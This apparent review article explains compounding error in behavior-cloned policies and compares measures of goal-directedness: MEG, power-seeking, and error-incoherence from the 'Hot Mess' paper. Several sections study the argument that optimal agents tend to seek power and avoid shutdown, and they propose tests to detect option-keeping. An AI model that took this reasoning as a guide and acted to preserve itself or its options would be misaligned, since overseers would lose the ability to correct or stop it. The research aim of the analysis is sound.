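# What behavior-cloned policies do in states their demonstrators never visited

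## How a cloned policy drifts away from its demonstrations

Behavior cloning trains a machine to perform a task by copying a demonstrator, which may be a human driver, the operator of a robot arm or another computer program. Engineers record the situations the demonstrator met and the actions it took, then fit a model, called a clone, that predicts the action from the situation. Training uses no reward signal, unlike reinforcement learning, the other main approach covered in Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and text generation as applications of imitation learning.

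A cloned policy is rarely a perfect copy, so it eventually does something the demonstrator would not have done, which may put it in a state the demonstrator would never have reached. The demonstrations contain no example of that state, and training put no constraint on the clone's action there. The clone might err more or less at random, fall back on a default or on a habit it learned along with the skill, pursue the demonstrator's goal, or take actions that keep many outcomes reachable. To tell which of these happens, it helps to know how the clone gets into such states and how quickly.

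### What the training loss covers

A state s is the situation at one moment, such as a camera image or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. An action is what the controller does in that state, and a policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A run lasts T steps, and T is called the horizon. To compare policies, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1 and adds up the expected costs over the run to get J(π).

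Cloning looks for the policy with the smallest loss ℓ on the recorded data. For a choice among a few actions, ℓ can be 1 when the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's and 0 when the two agree. For steering angles or joint speeds it is usually the squared distance between the two actions. In both cases training pushes down

> the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states s that the *demonstrator* visits,

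whereas performance in use depends on

> the average of ℓ(s, π) over the states s that the *clone* visits.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states the demonstrator visited and the states the clone visits. Engineers can't compute the average over the clone's states in advance, because those states change with the policy. They have to run the clone to find out which states it reaches. The usual test on held-out recordings doesn't help, because those recordings also come from the demonstrator's states.

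The problem is about as old as behavior cloning. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a small neural network to steer a converted Chevy van using a camera and a laser range finder. The network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images that varied the van's position relative to the road center. It then steered the real van along a 400-meter path through woods on the Carnegie Mellon campus at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to replace the artificial images with recordings of a person driving, but saw that the network would also need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, which a competent driver almost never provides.

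In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the states missing from the driver's demonstrations. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, so that the van appeared to be off center, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match. After about five minutes of training on a human driver's steering, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour. The method works because geometry gives the right recovery action for a displaced van, so nobody has to drive it off center to demonstrate one. In few other tasks can the recovery action be calculated so easily.

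### Compounding error in numbers

Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability 0.01 at each step while it is in the demonstrator's states, and a run lasts 100 steps. If the clone recovers immediately from every mistake, it takes an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong action per run.

If the clone never recovers, every step from the first mistake onward counts as one error. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over 100 steps gives about 37 expected errors. The error rate on the demonstrations and the validation score are the same in both cases.

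Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for plain cloning worsens with the square of the horizon. In the form that Ross and colleagues give, a clone with average error rate ε on the demonstrator's states satisfies

> J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

Over a run, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. A run with a mistake can score at most T worse than it should. Multiplying these bounds gives T²ε, which for the clone above is 100² × 0.01 = 100.

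The bound is 100, although the clone that never recovers has a cost of only 37, because the bound fixes the average error rate but not when the errors occur. In the worst case, the clone is always wrong on the first step and perfect in the demonstrator's states afterwards, but that first mistake leaves it lost for the whole run. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is still 0.01. An example from Ross and Bagnell reaches the bound when the demonstrator's own cost is zero, so no sharper general guarantee exists. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. Its numbers match a two-valued sequence in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips it back.

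| After a mistake, over 100 steps | Expected cost, ε = 0.01 | Expected cost, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The clone recovers at once | 1 | 0.1 |
| It stays wrong until another mistake cancels the error | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| It never recovers | 37.2 | 4.9 |
| It never recovers, and all the error falls on step one | 100 | 10 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the horizon to 200 steps nearly quadruples the cost for a clone that never recovers, from 4.9 to 18.8, which reflects the quadratic growth. The cost for a clone that recovers at once only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. Better accuracy lowers the cost in every row of the table, but the large differences between rows come from what the clone does after an error.

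### What sets the rate of drift

In some tasks, the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In these tasks u is a small constant, and a policy with error rate ε incurs at most uTε extra cost, which is linear in the horizon T. For this bound, ε must now be measured in the states the policy itself reaches. The demonstrator's ability to recover doesn't help a clone that has no examples of recovery. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, collects such examples by having the demonstrator label the states the learner reaches.

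*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts problems into three regimes by whether the clone's model class can represent the demonstrator's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the clone will reach.

In the *easy* regime, the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, so with enough data the error ε goes to zero and cannot compound.

In the *hard* regime, the policy class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, so some error always remains. The clone can also reach states the demonstrator never visits, and no demonstration shows how to recover from them. In the worst case, total error over T steps grows on the order of T²ε, where ε is the per-step error on the demonstrator's states, and this growth is unavoidable without more labels from the demonstrator.

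Spencer and colleagues call the regime between them *Goldilocks*. The model class still can't represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, but the demonstrator visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so the clone is never in any state more than C times as often as the demonstrator. The extra cost of plain cloning is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With C = 5 and u = 1, the 100-step clone's extra cost is at most 5 instead of 100.

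Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but this is hard to check from recordings because C depends on where the clone goes. They have firmer evidence that the standard tests in the imitation-learning literature of the time were easy, since plain cloning did very well on them once the model was large enough. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence about drift on a road.

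Foster and colleagues analyzed the favorable case for a deterministic demonstrator and a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, with each candidate using the same parameters at every time step. If a candidate has probability p of departing from the demonstrator somewhere in a run, each recorded run has probability p of revealing the difference. A candidate that matches the demonstrator in all n recorded runs therefore probably has a p no larger than about log(number of candidates)/n. For a million candidates and 1,000 runs, this bound is roughly 0.014, and it applies to the whole run regardless of its length. The expected loss of reward is at most p times the largest total reward a run can bring, so the length of the run matters only if longer runs can bring more reward.

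Their experimental results were consistent with this. They used reinforcement learning to train policies for a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, then cloned them using the logarithmic loss (which penalizes a clone for giving the demonstrator's action a low probability). With total reward on a fixed scale, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank a little. Cloned policies hardly drift in this setting, where the model can represent the demonstrator and there is enough data to pick the right candidate policy.

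The argument fails if no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, because every candidate then errs at some rate that more recordings cannot remove. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates this misspecification error from the errors due to limited demonstrations and imperfect search among policies, and notes that neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces the misspecification error.

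Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, looked for the effect of misspecification in simulated walking and running. Their demonstrators had access to the simulator's exact state, but the clones received only the last three observations, so a clone often lacked the information that determined the demonstrator's action. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. The clones' shortfall grew strongly with the horizon, even after correcting for the length of the run and the clone's average prediction error. Song and colleagues compare this with the flat curves of Foster and colleagues and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding than limited data.

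The comparison is between two papers with different simulators and training losses, so it isn't a controlled test, but it fits the theory and matters for applications. A human driver acts on a glance in the mirror or a memory of the last road sign, and a clone that sees only the front camera cannot represent that policy, however many hours of driving it is trained on.

### Continuous actions and action chunking

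The T²ε bound counts mistakes, which works poorly when actions are real numbers. A clone that steers 2.01 degrees where the demonstrator steered 2.00 has made a mistake by this count. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple class of functions that a learner can approximate to within 1/n from n samples, yet can be expected to miss the exact value every time. In that case ε equals 1 and the bound is useless, so the analysis has to consider whether small deviations grow or die out.

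*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) models the gap z between the current state and a nearby demonstrated state as a dynamical system. When z is small, it changes at a rate Az, where the matrix A combines the physics of the task with how sharply the policy's action changes as the state changes. The gap closes if all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, but it can grow exponentially if any has a positive real part. In their air-hockey example, a puck arrives at an unfamiliar angle and the robot arm moves slightly wrong, which takes it further from the states in its data, and it misses. Mehta and colleagues add a penalty for unstable eigenvalues to the cloning loss, but they note that a policy drawn too strongly to its data may stop there and leave the task unfinished.

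Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, even in stable systems. They consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the system runs freely and when the demonstrator controls it with a smooth, deterministic policy. For any learning method that returns a similarly simple policy, there are tasks on which the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 over 100 steps and more than 17,000 over 200.

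The proof constructs two possible systems, each with its own dynamics and demonstrator, and gives the learner too little data to tell them apart. Each demonstrator's policy is stable in its own system and unstable in the other, so a learner that matches the demonstrations closely must destabilize at least one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, every learned policy ended up with larger errors than a controller that did nothing, and even than one that acted at random.

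This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid it. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error, much as Pomerleau's shifted images helped the van. More complex policies can also help. In the simulation, a diffusion policy (which generates actions by gradually removing noise, as image generators do) drifted less than ordinary cloning, and action chunking reduced the drift further. Neither works in every case, because if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth.

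Action chunking means predicting several actions from one observation and executing some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly all current robot policies use it. A common explanation for its use is that it shortens the effective horizon, because a policy that selects actions once every ten steps has a tenth as many chances to make a mistake.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) with *delayed* policies, which choose a fresh action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, delayed policies matched or beat chunking. A shorter horizon cannot explain their success, because a delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one.

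Acting on observations from ten steps earlier helps the clone on these tasks partly because the demonstrators' own actions were easiest to predict from those observations, which suggests that human reactions lag. The rest of the benefit comes from errors compounding less. An observation from ten steps ago doesn't reflect any errors the clone has made since, so those errors cannot yet affect its choices.

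In other settings, delay did not fully explain chunking's performance. Lazzati and colleagues found that in these settings a chunking policy also behaves like an ensemble, because it has learned to predict the same action from many different delays. Picking the delay at random at each step matched chunking's performance in all of their simulated and real-world tests.

### Equal training loss, different behavior

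If a demonstrator keeps a car exactly on the center line, the recordings contain only one position, x = 0, and one steering correction, 0. Clone A might learn to correct by −0.5x and clone B by +0.05x. Both would have zero training loss, because both corrections are 0 at x = 0. Suppose each correction is added directly to the car's position, and a gust of wind pushes the car one centimeter off the line. Clone A then halves the error at every step, while clone B multiplies it by 1.05 and is 1.3 meters off the line after 100 steps.

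Real recordings are never this narrow, but they vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) construct two linear policies, one of which has much lower validation loss than the other but much higher error when it runs on its own. Its mistakes lie in directions in which the demonstrator's states hardly vary, so they add little to the loss. When the policy is in control, the same mistakes push the state in those directions.

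Zhang and colleagues then changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, while keeping the data, architecture and loss the same. The resulting policies performed better on control, robotics and language tasks, but their validation loss did not consistently improve. The cloning loss cannot distinguish between policies that act the same in every state the demonstrator visited. Which of these policies training produces, and therefore what the clone does in other states, depends on the architecture, the optimizer and chance features of the data.

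## How to tell noise, goal pursuit and option-keeping apart

The training loss doesn't determine what a clone does in an unfamiliar state, so researchers have to put the clone in one and watch. The behavior usually fits more than one explanation. A robot that comes to rest against a wall may have hit it by accident or may be repeating a habit. An observer already looking for a purpose could also say that the robot is protecting itself.

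### Why looking goal-directed proves little

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. If a reward function gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action, no other policy can collect more reward. The same reasoning applies to a single run. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behavior is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rates its exact sequence of twitches highest.

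The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that it matters whether the utility function is a useful description. A function that only lists a system's twitches is no shorter than the list itself and doesn't help predict the next twitch.

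The claim becomes testable once rewards depend only on outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers policies whose only reward is the value of the state in which the run ends. Suppose a policy can move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. If it is optimal, no state can be worth more than A, because the policy stays in A when it starts there. The same is true of every other starting state, so all final states must be worth the same, and in that case every policy is optimal. Observed from only one starting state, though, the policy would look as if it were pursuing that state.

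Consistency doesn't establish a goal either. A shopping cart with a bent wheel veers left every time, and it isn't trying to get anywhere.

### One state, four actions

In a simple example, a robot with a policy cloned from a human operator has drifted into a state missing from the recordings. It has four actions. *Stop* switches it off for good. *Forward* pushes it against a wall and leaves it in the same state, where it must choose again. *Return* takes it back to the demonstrated path and on to the demonstrator's goal. *Hub* takes it to a junction that leads to four different end states. A run can have seven lasting outcomes: off, at the wall, at the goal, or in one of the four end states beyond the hub.

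| How the robot chooses | Off | At the wall | At the goal | Beyond the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random action at every step | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A habit of going forward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The demonstrator's goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A goal drawn at random | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 |

In the first row, the robot picks each action with probability 1/4, but *forward* only returns it to the same choice, so each of the other three actions ends up with a third of the runs. The last row assumes that the seven outcomes have random values, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the robot heads for the best one. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and four of the seven lie beyond the hub, so the robot heads for the hub with probability 4/7.

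Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare the difference between these two rows to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. They also discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the character dies unless it climbs down a ladder. A player who presses a random button then dies four times out of five. A player who picks a random final screen and works out how to reach it will usually climb down, because most reachable screens require a living character.

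For the robot too, randomness strongly favors the hub only when it determines which outcome the robot chooses. Four-sevenths of clones with random goals would enter the hub, but only a quarter would if chance in training merely decided which single action each clone repeats. Evidence that cloned policies keep their options open must therefore include evidence that they select outcomes at all.

The robot with the forward habit never switches itself off, and over any number of runs it survives as reliably as a machine designed to protect itself. But the habit doesn't depend on what *stop* would lead to, and the robot survives only because the wall is solid.

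### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure noise by giving a fixed model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error into two parts:

> error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the spread of the individual results around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a set of tasks q:

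> error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q)

A model that makes the same errors every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

For the robot, each run's result can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the place where the run ended and a 0 for the others. The correct result is the demonstrator's goal, and bias² and variance are calculated from squared distances. Random actions give an average result of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/3. Bias² and variance are then both 2/3, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. The forward habit has a bias² of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.

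A robot that always heads for the same end state beyond the hub also scores 0. A low score rules out noise in the outcome, but it doesn't distinguish a habit from the pursuit of a wrong goal. Yet Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that they switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. The robot at the wall supports that objection, because its error-incoherence is as low as possible but few people would call its behavior coherent.

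High scores can also be misleading. Suppose a robot reaches the goal in 90% of its runs and switches itself off in the other 10%. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, even though it fails the same way every time. When there is only one way to fail, this squared-error version of the measure equals the success rate.

The repeated runs also have to come from one clone. If seven clones each pursued a different one of the seven outcomes, none would vary between runs. Pooling their runs would give an error-incoherence of 0.36, so a difference in goals would look like noise.

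### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of a policy's actions. One assumes that the policy pursues a utility function U with some degree of skill, and the other that it acts at random. For a policy π,

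> MEG(π, U) = the largest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [log p_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

where the sum runs over the decisions in a run and the average is over π's own runs. For a single decision, p_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β stands for skill. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, a large positive β picks out the best action, and a large negative β picks out the worst. Of all policies that achieve a given expected utility, p_β is the most random (it has the "maximum entropy" of the name), so it assumes nothing about the policy beyond how well it does.

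In the paper's example, a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing at random between left and right gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG counts reliable failure as much as reliable success.

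We can treat the robot's first choice as a single decision, with a utility of 1 for the demonstrator's goal and 0 for everything else. Always choosing *return* scores the maximum, log 4 or 1.39, and acting randomly scores 0. The forward habit scores 0.29 because a policy that avoids the goal would choose *forward* one time in three, which predicts the habit slightly better than a random guess of one in four. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of the measure, in which the habit would score −0.29.

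MEG therefore separates the habit from pursuit of the demonstrator's goal if the researcher names the goal beforehand. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If that class includes a function that rewards being at the wall, the habit also scores 1.39. They define utility over states, not actions, to avoid the trivial result that every policy maximizes some utility function. This restriction doesn't prevent that result in a state where each action leads to a different place.

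Their experiment in a small grid world shows a related problem. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured policies optimal for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described them better than the one they were optimized for.

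Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this difficulty is general. A mouse takes the same path to the cheese whether it wants that piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or keep it for later. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. Even if they are right, a researcher can still test which description correctly predicts a cloned policy's next action after its surroundings change.

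Rajcic and Søgaard also describe mazes in which the measure can't distinguish a mouse with a goal from a mouse without one. One maze has no cheese, and in another every move ends in the same black hole. Similarly, a driving policy's actions show little about its goals when the car is already sliding off a cliff.

The most serious limit of MEG for clones is that it describes a policy only in the states the policy visits. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently in the first state and so spend their time in different regions. A high score on the demonstrated path is therefore weak evidence about what the clone pursues once it leaves that path.

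Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the single utility function with a large number of them. Their score is a ratio:

> G(π) = P(π, when we draw a random reward function and optimize for it) / P(π, when we draw a random policy)

With random rewards on the robot's seven outcomes, going to the hub scores (4/7)/(1/4), or about 2.3. The other three actions each score (1/7)/(1/4), or about 0.6. A robot that pursues the demonstrator's goal gets the same score as a robot stuck at the wall. Both score below 1, the score of a policy that is equally likely under both kinds of draw. The ratio is high for behavior that suits many goals, so it detects option-keeping better than it detects any particular goal.

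Computing G directly is impractical in most environments, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell reward-based policies from random ones, using 10,000 small random environments. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that led straight back to the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often, so the forward habit would count as a sign of randomness even though it is perfectly regular.

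### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from there. They draw many reward functions R from some distribution, work out how well an optimal agent could do on each, and take the average:

> POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

V*(s, R) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

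Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. The power of a state with k lasting outcomes within reach is then the expected maximum of their rewards, which is k/(k + 1). The off state and the demonstrator's goal each have a power of 1/2, because only one outcome is within reach from either. The hub has a power of 4/5, because four outcomes are within reach. The state at the wall has a power of 7/8, because all seven are.

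Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if it leads to a state with more power. *Forward* is therefore the most power-seeking of the four actions. The robot with the habit takes it forever and never uses any of the options it preserves. A robot designed to keep its power as high as possible would behave exactly the same way.

A robot with a random goal would probably not stay at the wall, because it stays only if the wall is the outcome it values most, which has a probability of 1/7. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that idles in the middle of a room. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward won't stay in that spot for good, but it may well pass through. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, however, so under most reward functions it does better to avoid shutdown entirely.

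The formula for power depends on the environment and a distribution of reward functions, but not on a policy. Changing the distribution can completely change the result. For example, a distribution that rewards only being off gives the off state the most power. Turner and colleagues handle this by counting over rearrangements of the rewards, and Turner and Tadepalli later extended this approach beyond optimal agents.

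How finely the researcher divides up the outcomes matters too. The 4/7 figure for the hub comes from counting its four end states as separate outcomes. If the robot's goals didn't distinguish between them, there would be only four outcomes, and a random goal would lead the robot to the hub 1/4 of the time.

### Three tests

All three measures leave some explanations tied when the robot stays in one fixed situation. Changing the situation can separate them.

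The simplest test is to repeat the run from the same state and record where the robot ends up. If three endings are possible and the robot acts so randomly that each is equally likely, the chance that five runs all end the same way is 1 in 81. If it follows a habit or a fixed goal, the runs always end the same way. Endings are better evidence than actions, because a robot with two equally good routes to its goal might pick between them at random.

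Policies that contain no randomness complicate matters because they repeat the same action in an identical state, even if that action is an accident of training. The researcher can vary the state slightly, for instance by moving the robot a centimeter to the side. If such small changes lead to widely different outcomes, the original action was arbitrary. Hägele and colleagues do something similar with language models by giving a different set of worked examples with each attempt at a multiple-choice question.

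The researcher can tell a habit from a goal by shuffling what lies behind the four actions, making sure the robot can see the new layout, and starting it again. A robot that pursues the demonstrator's goal will change its action to reach the same outcome as before, while one with the forward habit will keep its action and get a different outcome. It takes several shuffles to be sure, because the goal will sometimes land behind *forward*. If each position is equally likely, a robot with the habit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the goal five times out of five, and a robot acting at random has a 1 in 243 chance.

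MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that correlate with them in the original data. This can work only if the landmarks move separately from the goal. If a painted line still leads to the goal after every shuffle, a clone that has only learned to follow the line will pass the test.

A robot that fails the test may still have the goal but lack the skill to reach it from an unfamiliar position. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has, instead of how well it does overall. For the robot, that means first checking that it can recognize the path and follow it from a short distance away.

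According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), well-designed interventions can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent maximizes utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and if everything relevant is observable. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, and a cloned policy outside its training data is hardly more likely to generalize perfectly. The test can still show that a clone's behavior tracks the goal when the goal is moved, which a fixed habit would not do.

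So far, the forward habit looks the same as a policy that keeps its options open by waiting at the wall. Replacing the wall with a steep drop, so that *forward* ends the run for good, distinguishes them. The robot with the habit drives over the edge, while the robot that maximizes its power now goes to the hub, because *forward* leads to a state with a power of only 1/2. A robot that acts at random goes over the edge in a quarter of runs, and one that pursues a random goal does so in one-seventh.

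A robot that pursues the demonstrator's goal also avoids the drop, since it can't reach the goal from the bottom. The researcher can distinguish it from an option-keeper by also permanently blocking the way to the goal. Going to the hub then doesn't help the robot reach the goal, but it still keeps four end states within reach. The blockage has to look permanent to the robot, because a goal-pursuing robot that expects the way to reopen has a good reason to stay intact.

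Human operators steer away from drops, so a clone may turn aside from anything that looks like an edge out of copied habit. A better test uses an exit that resembles nothing in the recordings, such as a door that locks behind the robot. The robot needs some way to find out that the door locks. Otherwise, driving through it is no evidence about whether the robot keeps its options open.

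## The case for incoherent error

A clone may have no aim in states outside its demonstrations. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a general form of this idea, the "hot mess" theory. Humans are intelligent yet often work against their own plans, whereas much of the worry about advanced AI assumes that a very intelligent system would consistently pursue a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein had five people rank 60 entities, including organisms, famous humans, institutions and machine-learning models, by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

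Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and the pattern may have another explanation. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that smarter things operate in more varied environments and so behave in more varied ways, which observers mistake for incoherence. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, instead of relying on impressions. They also gave two theoretical reasons to expect incoherent failures.

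### Why a trained network might not optimize anything

A dynamical system is anything whose current state determines its next one, perhaps with some randomness. A language model is a dynamical system when it writes, because each word it adds changes the input for the next prediction. A cloned driving policy and its car also form one, since each turn of the wheel changes the next camera image.

An optimizer is a dynamical system that keeps moving toward the best value of some quantity. Hägele and colleagues argue that systems that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a system drawn at random would almost certainly not be one. The number of conditions needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Training has to make the network an optimizer and give it the right goal, and they think it is unclear which of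 the two will be more robust as models grow.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this argument would apply equally to systems that write grammatical English. Those also have measure zero, but language models write it well because training doesn't choose systems at random. One of the Hot Mess paper's authors replied that nearly every interesting property is rare in this sense, and that the point was that developers have to work hard to get each one. The argument therefore can't show that trained networks fail to optimize. It has more force for a clone in an off-distribution state, where the training loss doesn't constrain the action. Any purposeful behavior there has to carry over from the states the demonstrator visited.

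The second reason is that variance usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it. Suppose every step adds an independent random displacement with a variance of 1. If a clone never corrects its position, its total displacement has a variance of 100 after 100 steps. If it instead halves its existing displacement at every step, the variance settles at about 1.33. Hägele and colleagues add that actions in the real world are often irreversible, which makes such correction difficult.

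But consistent errors accumulate too. If each step also pushes the uncorrected clone 0.1 to the left, it is 10 units off on average after 100 steps. Bias² is then 100, the same as the variance, and error-incoherence is 0.5. After 400 steps the variance is 400 but bias² is 1,600, so error-incoherence has fallen to 0.2. Accumulation makes long runs fail incoherently only if the consistent part of the error is very small or the clone corrects it. Experiments are needed to tell whether real networks meet either condition.

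### A transformer cloned from an optimizer

In the experiment closest to behavior cloning, Hägele and colleagues used an optimization program as the demonstrator. The program looks for the lowest point of a quadratic loss,

> f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position in four dimensions, b is the position where f is lowest, and the matrix A sets how steeply f rises in each direction. The researchers generated A at random with a condition number of 50, so f curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. In two dimensions, the surface would look like a long, narrow valley.

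The demonstrator uses steepest descent with a fixed step norm, always moving a distance of 0.005 in the direction in which f falls fastest. In a valley given by ½(x² + 50y²), its step from (1, 0.1) goes five times as far across the valley as along it, even though the lowest point is ten times as far along the valley as across it. The steps never get shorter, so the demonstrator generally can't settle exactly on the lowest point.

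The researchers generated 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each from random starting points around the minimum, and held back a tenth of the runs for validation. Each training example paired a position with the demonstrator's next step, both written as strings of digits and signs. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the digits of the step. The training data contained only positions from the demonstrator's runs.

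The researchers tested each transformer by adding its predicted step to its position and feeding the result back as the next input, so its errors carried over into later steps. They ran this for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measured how far the final positions were from the minimum on average, and variance measured how widely they scattered. Both used a distance weighted by A, so that an error across the valley counted for more than an equal error along it.

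Error-incoherence rose during the run for models of every size. The small models reached a point where they could no longer follow the correct path and stalled. Stalling reduced their variance, so their error-incoherence leveled off at a lower value. Larger models followed the path for longer, and in one example run the largest matched it almost perfectly. Increasing model size reduced both bias and variance, but it reduced bias much faster.

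Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. They found that bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. If a model had learned the wrong objective and only became more skillful with size, variance would fall and bias would remain, because its runs would end closer together around the wrong point. As an invented example, suppose a small model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 1, and a large one has 0.01 and 0.1. The total error drops from 2 to 0.11, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.91 because variance makes up most of the remaining error.

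According to the critique, though, bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. A small model that stalls halfway down the valley doesn't prefer that spot, so the drop in bias may only mean that larger models are more capable. David Johnston, commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, still counted the result as evidence that models learn the right targets first, but left open how strong that evidence is.

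The design limits that strength because the transformer's only input is its current position and the minimum is always in the same place. The transformer can therefore succeed by memorizing which step to take from each position, without representing a goal. Moving the minimum would not show whether it does represent one, because its input does not include the minimum's location.

The variance also differs from the variance in repeated attempts at one task. Each transformer always chose its most probable digit, so two runs from the same position would be identical, and the scatter appears to come from the different starting points. By that measure, a clone that never moved would look highly incoherent despite doing the same thing every time, because its final positions would be its starting positions, spread all around the minimum.

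The demonstrations begin at thousands of points on all sides of the minimum, so a clone that strays is often near a position from another recorded run, where the data contain a good step. This is closer to the Goldilocks regime of Spencer and colleagues than to a car that has left the road. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small errors over a long run than about states far from any demonstration.

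### Longer runs, larger models and averaging

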